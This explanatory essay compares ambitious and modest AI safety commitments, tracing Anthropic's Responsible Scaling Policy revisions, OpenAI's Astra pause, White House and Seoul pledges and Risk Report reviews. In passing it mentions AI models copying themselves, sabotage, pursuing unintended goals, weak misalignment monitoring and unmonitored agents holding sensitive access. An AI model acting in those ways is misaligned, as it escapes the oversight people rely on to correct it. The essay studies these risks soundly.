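# Whether an Ambitious AI Safety Commitment That Is Broken Beats a Modest One That Is Kept

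## When is a safety commitment ambitious, and when is it broken?

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will handle dangerous models. The most detailed ones appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include AI help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

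Companies have since weakened or withdrawn some of the most demanding promises. This raises the question of whether an ambitious promise that a company later breaks does more good than a modest one it keeps. People discussing this question can easily misunderstand each other because "ambitious" and "broken" each have several meanings.

### What a safety framework contains

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides a typical framework into four parts. The company identifies how its models could cause a catastrophe, tests them for the relevant abilities, sets safeguards for each level of ability, and adopts internal rules to ensure that staff follow the other three parts. Most of the disputed promises are in the third part, on safeguards.

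These commitments usually take an if-then form. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the example of a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no special expertise. A model reaches the capability threshold if it could coach this person to a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The company may then release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. If the company cannot do both, it holds the model back until it can, which probably means stopping further training once the warning signs appear. This last step is the pause commitment, and it is the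 step that could make a company fall behind its competitors.

Not every framework goes that far. METR found that nine of the twelve include capability thresholds, nine (a slightly different set) include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. The wording also varies a lot. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, while the clause METR quotes from NVIDIA's framework mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

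OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model can count as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human involvement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out for an upcoming model, Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company attributed this pause to both Astra and a separate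 security incident, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, the company released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### Two senses of "ambitious"

A commitment can be ambitious because following it would remove a great deal of risk, or because following it is hard. The two often go together, but a company could also promise something difficult that protects nobody, or close a serious gap with little effort. A commitment can also be precise without being ambitious. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set itself a release limit of less than 1 in 2 on a test of dishonesty called MASK, so a model that is dishonest in 49 cases out of 100 passes.

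Alaga and colleagues grade the two senses separately. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, in three groups. Effectiveness covers whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, adherence covers whether the company will follow it, and assurance covers whether outsiders can check either of those. Difficulty is part of adherence, under a criterion called feasibility, where graders ask whether the measures are realistic or "overly ambitious given the developer's current capabilities and constraints". They consider whether the necessary science exists or will exist in time, whether anyone else has managed the same thing, and whether the company has the people and money.

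So one demanding clause can raise a commitment's effectiveness grade while lowering its feasibility grade. For example, a promise to protect model weights at RAND Security Level 5, a step above the level meant to stop theft by state-level attackers, would be a very strong safeguard if the company kept it, so the effectiveness grade should rise. But Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, maintains that nobody can currently reach that level, so the feasibility grade should fall. Alaga and colleagues mention the more extreme possibility that the ideal framework is one in which a company trains no frontier models until it can formally verify that they are safe. Such a rule would be about as effective as any, but a commercial AI developer would be very unlikely to follow it.

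They mark down infeasible promises because a developer may rely on its commitments as its actual plan for controlling risk, then discover that it cannot carry them out when it already has the dangerous model. A less impressive plan that worked would have been safer, so their argument does not depend on reputation.

They also advise against combining the grades into one. A framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on everything else "would not be praiseworthy", they write, though its average would look fine. They concede that the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may disagree about where a C ends and a D begins. Still, the rubric stops people from unknowingly using the word "ambitious" as both praise and criticism.

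Difficulty is the more useful sense of "ambitious" for comparing promises. An ambitious commitment asks for much more than the company would otherwise do and may prove hard to meet. A modest commitment stays close to what the company already does or can easily do. The same promise can therefore be ambitious one year and modest a few years later. Anthropic's third tier of safeguards, ASL-3, includes protection against theft of model weights by non-state attackers. Before reaching that tier, Anthropic reported that several teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of reaching it in time. By 2026 the protections were in place, and Williams and Freund could describe a promise to maintain them as relatively modest.

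### Ways of not keeping a promise

A commitment is most plainly broken when it is in force, its conditions apply, and the company does not do what the commitment requires. For example, a company is in breach if it releases a model above a threshold without the required safeguards. In California, this can now also be a legal matter, because Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still have considerable control over what it contains.

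Partial fulfilment is much harder to judge from outside, as OpenAI's handling of Astra shows. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI halted some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. If the rule required a full stop, the company kept only part of it. But the rule can also be read more loosely, so that OpenAI met it by defining the new controls and stopping whatever fell short of them. The company's public posts do not settle which reading is right.

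A company can also change a promise before it has to act on it. Anthropic did this openly in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment. It published its reasons (Anthropic, 2026) and keeps the old versions of the policy on its website with the changes marked. People dispute whether this counts as breaking a promise. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey say they can be updated, so readers had fair warning, and some changes add to a framework. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) has a later notice of an extra tier of capability levels, added in April 2026. But a pause commitment is only useful if it holds when pausing is against the company's interests. A company that revises the commitment at that point has kept to the letter of its policy, but that does little for anyone who was counting on the pause.

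A company can also withdraw a safety commitment by deleting it without an announcement. A third-party review in July 2026 found that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). When a company silently deletes a promise, outsiders keep expecting safeguards it is no longer obliged to build, until someone compares the old text with the new.

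Even when a company announces a revision, it can be hard to tell how much the commitment has weakened. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", and that after its April 2025 revision it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This is less of a retreat than it sounds, because the old rule, as the Carnegie Endowment quotes it, applied to a model's score *after* safeguards. A very capable model could already qualify if the safeguards lowered its risk enough. OpenAI loosened its commitment more clearly by saying it would now also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

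That second change is an escape clause, a written condition under which a company may stop following its own commitment. The Carnegie Endowment recommends such clauses for early voluntary commitments, so that a careful company does not have to hold back while a careless one gets ahead. Using an escape clause does not break the commitment, but the more easily its condition is met, the weaker the commitment is. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could happen in an ordinary year in a competitive industry. The commitment still looked unilateral, but it now depended on what competitors did.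 Williams and Freund add that many people still took the pause commitment as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

A company may also do a fair amount of safety work that it never promised, or no longer promises. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, so that safety and security measures could keep up. Any estimate of what a promise achieved has to subtract such work.

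### The decision and the result

Companies choose what to promise before they know how things will turn out. In 2023 nobody could be sure when models would reach the thresholds, whether anyone could build the safeguards by then, or what rivals would do. The Carnegie Endowment calls this early work "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that much of it could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A broken promise may therefore have been sensible when it was made, and a company can keep a reckless one by luck, for example because its models turn out less dangerous than it feared. The adherence grades in the rubric are forecasts, so a company that keeps a promise it was unlikely to keep has not shown that the forecast was wrong.

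If a company's managers promise ten safeguards while expecting to deliver six, they deceive people on the day of publication, whatever happens afterwards. In a case of failed ambition, the company intended to deliver and had some reason to think it could. Outsiders can't see intentions, but they can look for a budget, enough qualified staff and a named person responsible for each task, all of which the rubric includes. A grand promise with none of these starts to look like safety-washing, the use of safety claims to appear responsible without a matching change in conduct. It might also be carelessness, where nobody at the company checked whether the promise could be kept.

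An honest promise becomes dishonest when a company decides not to follow it but leaves it on its website. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments "that won't be followed in practice". They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, but outsiders' doubts are not evidence of what the company believed.

### Two invented companies

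Suppose company A promises ten safeguards and delivers six, while company B promises four and delivers all four. Without a promise, each company would have delivered three. For simplicity, assume that every safeguard is equally useful.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards promised | 10 | 4 |
| Safeguards delivered | 6 | 4 |
| Delivered without any promise | 3 | 3 |
| Added by the promise | 3 | 1 |
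| Promised but missing | 4 | 0 |

B kept all its promises and A broke four of its ten, yet A's commitment added three safeguards and B's added one. That comparison depends on what each company would have done anyway, which is the one row of the table that outsiders never see. The table would also look the same if A's managers had planned on only six safeguards from the start, so a good result doesn't show that they promised in good faith.

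Assuming that all the safeguards are equally useful is generous to A. The Carnegie Endowment points out that in security, one weak link can dramatically weaken the whole system. If A's four missing safeguards include the one that secures the model weights, the other six may protect very little.

The comparison changes if a regulator was about to make A's four missing safeguards compulsory, but read A's pledge and decided there was no need. Without the pledge, A would have had seven safeguards, its usual three plus the four required by law. With the pledge it has six. A's pledge has therefore done harm, leaving it with one safeguard fewer, while B's still added one. The result depends on how many safeguards the regulator had planned to require. If it had planned to require three, A's pledge would have made no difference. If it had planned to require only two, A would have had five without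 the pledge, so the pledge would have added one, the same as B's.

The way A breaks its promise also matters. If A announces early that the four safeguards are not coming, the regulator can go back to its original plan, and A ends up with all ten after a delay. If A quietly deletes the four lines, A stays at six until somebody notices. If A's promise had carried a prominent escape clause from the beginning, the regulator might never have dropped its rule.

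## What did Anthropic promise in 2023 and withdraw in 2026?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it dropped the pause commitment in the fifth. By then it had loosened several smaller promises. People who say Anthropic broke its word and people who say it didn't can both cite the wording of the early versions.

### The 2023 text

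Anthropic modeled its 2023 policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, required stricter safeguards than the one below it. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

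Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures those models required. Scaling included better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, so the company couldn't avoid the rule by making a model smarter with the same amount of computing power.

Anthropic also described how a pause would work. It would test a model for ASL-3 abilities each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months. It aimed to make the tests trigger early enough that effective compute could grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, training had to stop while staff checked for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, training could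 resume only once Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The exception for an "extreme emergency" was narrow. Anthropic would use it only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The exception did not cover ordinary carelessness by a competitor. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic added that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

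Anthropic also told the British government, in a statement titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that the policy was a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting", and singled out the pause as perhaps the most notable part.

### What Anthropic loosened before 2026

In the first major rewrite of its policy, in October 2024, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not in place. But as a softer first step, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could now approve interim measures that gave the same level of protection and were quicker to set up, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, Anthropic would take the model out of use or delete the weights, though it expected to need such steps rarely.

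This version also had the wider, competitor-based escape clause that Williams and Freund describe. Anthropic left the clause out of its list of the version's most notable changes and described the update as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only the list would have thought the pause was as firm as before.

At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of the 2023 policy in small ways. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set was not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is easy to believe about a three-day delay but harder to check for tests that may have understated what a model could do. It changed two of the rules it had fallen short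 of, extending the testing interval from three months to six and no longer requiring the sixfold buffer.

The next two edits came just before Anthropic started using ASL-3 safeguards. In 2023 it had left ASL-4 almost blank but promised to define the warning signs for that level before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it was better to review the whole list of thresholds with each upgrade. This reasoning has some merit, and the same update did add a new weapons threshold and split the threshold for AI research into two. But the original promise was meant to stop the company from reaching one level with no plan for the next. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and nine months later it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

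Anthropic recorded the removal in the changelog at the back of the policy. In the shorter note on its website, it mentioned the new review but not the promise the review replaced.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had covered every insider except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It no longer covered any insider working for a state or any other sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft of the weights. It also argued that few employees could carry out such a theft. Both points are reasonable, but an employee with access is an obvious route for stealing weights, and Anthropic stopped requiring protection against the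 most capable employees in the same month that it began to apply the standard.

None of these edits removed the pause, but they lowered what Anthropic had to achieve in order to avoid one.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It now keeps two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger safeguards went into the second list, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

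| What AI models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about RAND Security Level 4 |
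| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the models' own goals |

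In the first and third rows, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation, though it gives no guarantee. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is larger in the other two. For the most capable systems, the company expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. That is a promise about its rank, and the leader could still be quite dangerous if every company were careless.

An appendix keeps a form of the pause as a conditional commitment. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead. Anthropic will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

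Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless. The first condition fails because Anthropic isn't in the lead, and the second fails because one rival is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if safeguards were missing, however its rivals behaved. Commercial pressure is strongest in a close race with at least one careless competitor, so Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause in the case where people most wanted it.

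Version 3.0 has two new parts. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals with progress reports. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", but it hopes they will work as a forcing function and will try not to weaken any of them merely because it cannot reach them. The other is a series of Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which the company explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

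In a Risk Report, Anthropic may defend a decision partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its models add to what other companies' models already create. This is close to the excuse it rejected in its 2023 footnote. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The company must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. Outside review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions.

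### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and other companies that a model had crossed a threshold.

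The second reason was political. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time models became very dangerous, but by 2026 the US federal government had made little progress on safety. Third, the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause for years without ever having to pause, by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy. It said this would betray the purpose of the policy, which is a fair point in its favour.

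Anthropic's argument about competitors explains the change less well. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. The company also conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise to pause because of what it expected to happen.

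It may have been close, though. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its first threshold for automated AI research, but warned that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

### Four more versions and a threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix did not require a pause. Anthropic had always been free to pause, and it described the new sentence as a clarification.

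The same version defines the threshold for automated AI research more clearly. Models reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly has a lot to do with it. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If bigger training runs and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9).

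Version 3.2, on 29 April, strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Some later edits loosened the policy. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model previously met the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team, but now it has to be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the new threshold tracks the real threat better, but it also looks harder to meet.

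Version 3.4, on 8 July, changed the AI research threshold again. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI tools kept it at that usual pace, the tools would have doubled the speed of progress. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met in that case, because it wants to identify the point where progress speeds up sharply. The company admitted that this point "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also stopped giving the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive it, and the rest get a lightly edited version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains the revised thresholds and the changes to review.

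Some of the new public goals have gone well. In April Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned security research projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its target date. The company wanted the system to match or beat all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, and had given itself only moderate odds of success.

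In November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI research, in a filing for its planned share sale that Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

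The old pause commitment was meant for this kind of moment. In the 2024 version, Anthropic expected that a model capable of dramatically speeding up AI progress would need protection against theft by governments and a strong argument that the model was not pursuing harmful goals of its own. Without the required safeguards, the company would have had to restrict deployment and further scaling. That rule covered particular models, so it might not yet have applied to a forecast about future ones. Under version 3, meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's own plans and possibly an outside review, but the company has to delay only if one of the two conditions in the appendix also holds.

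Anthropic did slow down that month, at least in part. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), devoted a section of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to the company's voluntary actions, and Eadicicco reports that he announced the pause on general releases in the same essay. The 2023 promise covered training as well as release.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment before it had to pause, so the dispute is over whether the company had promised not to withdraw it.

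Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he always saw the policy as a first attempt at a completely new way of managing risk, and one that was bound to change a great deal, not just in its details. He also points out that his earlier writing on if-then commitments discussed escape clauses and treated the commitments mainly as a path to regulation. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

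Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit in the AI safety community, says he had been questioning Anthropic employees about an earlier, vaguer understanding that the company would not push forward the state of the art. By his account, employees told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that bound the company, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He says none of them told him that it depended on competitors adopting similar policies. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whom he found consistent on the subject.

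Karnofsky replies that he has seen many claims like this but surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom. Outsiders can't check Habryka's account because it rests on private conversations, but they can read Anthropic's statement to the British government, which contains the word "unilaterally".

Critics most often cite a statement by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who defended the policy in 2023. A critic had complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger answered that the policy made the conditions very clear. Some people took this as an assurance that Anthropic would pause under those conditions. Hubinger says he was only explaining what the text contained at the time, and that he had always said the approach depended on governments turning such policies into law. His reading fits the exchange, but Habryka answers that the text never included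 the condition that mattered most, which was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea.

The 2023 document contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic said on the first page that the policy would evolve, and it set out a procedure for changing it that included board approval, so the wording was clearly not permanent. But Anthropic also said that it expected most changes to be incremental, and the only "substantial loosening" it described was for an extreme emergency. It would have had little need for that exception if it could remove the pause through an ordinary update because competitors were moving too fast. It also called the ASL-3 safeguards "difficult, binding constraints" and labeled its internal forecasts "not hard commitments", which suggests that its other promises were hard commitments.

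A careful reader in 2023 could therefore reasonably have expected Anthropic to revise its tests and safeguards but keep the pause. The wider escape clause added in October 2024 made that expectation less reasonable, but only for people who noticed it. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. That charge is largely fair for those who relied on the 2023 wording. Anthropic followed its own rules for changing the policy openly, but it had given people good reason to think that competition alone would not be enough to change the pause commitment.

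## Are modest safety commitments kept?

The case for modest commitments depends on companies keeping them. If they don't, the public gets a smaller promise with no more certainty that it will be kept. The record since 2023 offers some evidence that companies do keep them, though less than one might expect for promises that require so little.

### The White House commitments

The widest test so far concerns eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, share safety information, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change, but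 none promised to hold back a model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

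The sixteen companies did worst on model weight security, with an average of 17 percent. This commitment had three indicators, covering cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. Eleven of the companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points.

The researchers gave a company zero whenever they could not find enough evidence in its own published material, and they did not use leaks or press reports. The eleven companies that scored zero therefore did not necessarily leave their weights unguarded. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security could have scored zero by keeping quiet about it. Some silence is sensible, because a detailed account of the defences would also help a thief. Some of the companies hardly develop models at all, so they may have had little to protect.

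The scores can also be too high, because a company could earn a point by describing a practice that no outsider had checked. So 53 percent measures how much companies reported doing, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower.

The wording is so vague that a breach is hard to prove even with good evidence. For example, the signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company that halved its team could still claim to have empowered the people who were left. The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose models stayed behind the leaders could argue that it had promised nothing about them. In September the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own best model.

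Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria for a pass because the original commitments had none. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

### The Seoul deadline

Deadlines are easier to check. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Publishing a framework takes far less work than building the safeguards it describes. Even so, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs only in the last days before the summit or as it opened. xAI published a draft that applied only to future models and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that date and published the finished policy in August.

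In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR found twelve frameworks, all from companies that had signed. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories had failed to produce one, though some of the eight may have published material that METR did not count.

In Seoul, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. Only eight of the twelve published frameworks include conditions for halting development. The Seoul pledge combined this ambitious promise with a modest one to publish a framework, and companies kept the modest one more often.

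### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

A model card describes what a model can do, how its developer tested it and what risks remain. Google researchers helped invent the format. In its White House commitments, Google agreed to publish reports on safety evaluations of significant new models, and in Seoul it agreed to be open about how it assesses risk and how outsiders such as governments take part. Once a company has done the tests, writing up the results takes little work.

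On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card. Within days anyone could use it free in the Gemini app. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already done safety testing, and that the card would come when the model became generally available. Her explanation did not account for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available and also had no card.

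The six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that it contained too little to judge the model's risks and did not mention Google's own safety framework. In the following weeks, Google published more detail, including that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, which people needed to know when the model came out.

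On 30 June, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and staged a mock trial of the company for breaking its Seoul promises. The protest was organised by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI open letter. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to say when it would publish safety evaluations for future models. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also told TIME magazine that it had shared the model with the British government's AI Security Institute only after the public release.

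By Google's definition, the card was two months early, because the model did not become generally available until 17 June. But a promise to publish safety information at release does little good if a company can give millions of people access to a model and call it an experiment. Even if Google kept to the wording of its commitments, it failed to serve their purpose for at least three weeks.

Google's practice then improved. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, again as a preview, it published the model card the same day. The protest and the letter may have helped, but European Union rules on documenting large models had also taken effect in August.

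Other companies have published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

### Anthropic's smaller promises

Anthropic expected to keep the promises that replaced its pause commitment, including the one to publish regular Risk Reports. It published the first report with the new policy in February 2026, and the second on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That was just inside the six-month limit. The next report is due in February 2027, so Anthropic has faced only one deadline under the schedule so far.

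The August report showed that Anthropic had unknowingly fallen short of another modest promise, to maintain its ASL-3 protections. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the report's section on chemical and biological weapons disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests and a central part of those protections. But Anthropic had also promised to report lapses in its safeguards, and it kept that promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other awkward disclosures, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

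METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report's conclusion about the risk from automated AI research but found that the report did not adequately support it.

METR's October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from this was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they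 also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or block its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic kept its promise to publish a Risk Report, but the report did not show what a worried reader would most want to know. In its policy, Anthropic also promises a third-party compliance review about once a year. The review will check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether those procedures worked.

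METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much deeper access. It agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If evaluators with inside access cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the public has little chance of catching a breach. The public also sees much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other AI developers.

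### The Roadmap goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive lists the Frontier Safety Roadmap goals that the company has finished, changed or dropped. The outcomes below are the company's own account.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Write an internal report on customer data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
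| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Study what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly met, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that ties outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check systematically that Claude's training follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
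| Build a method for finding jailbreaks that matches the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

This is a good record. The jailbreak result is especially strong because the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took a day or two, while the bounty took weeks or months. Five other goals remain open, and none has reached its target date.

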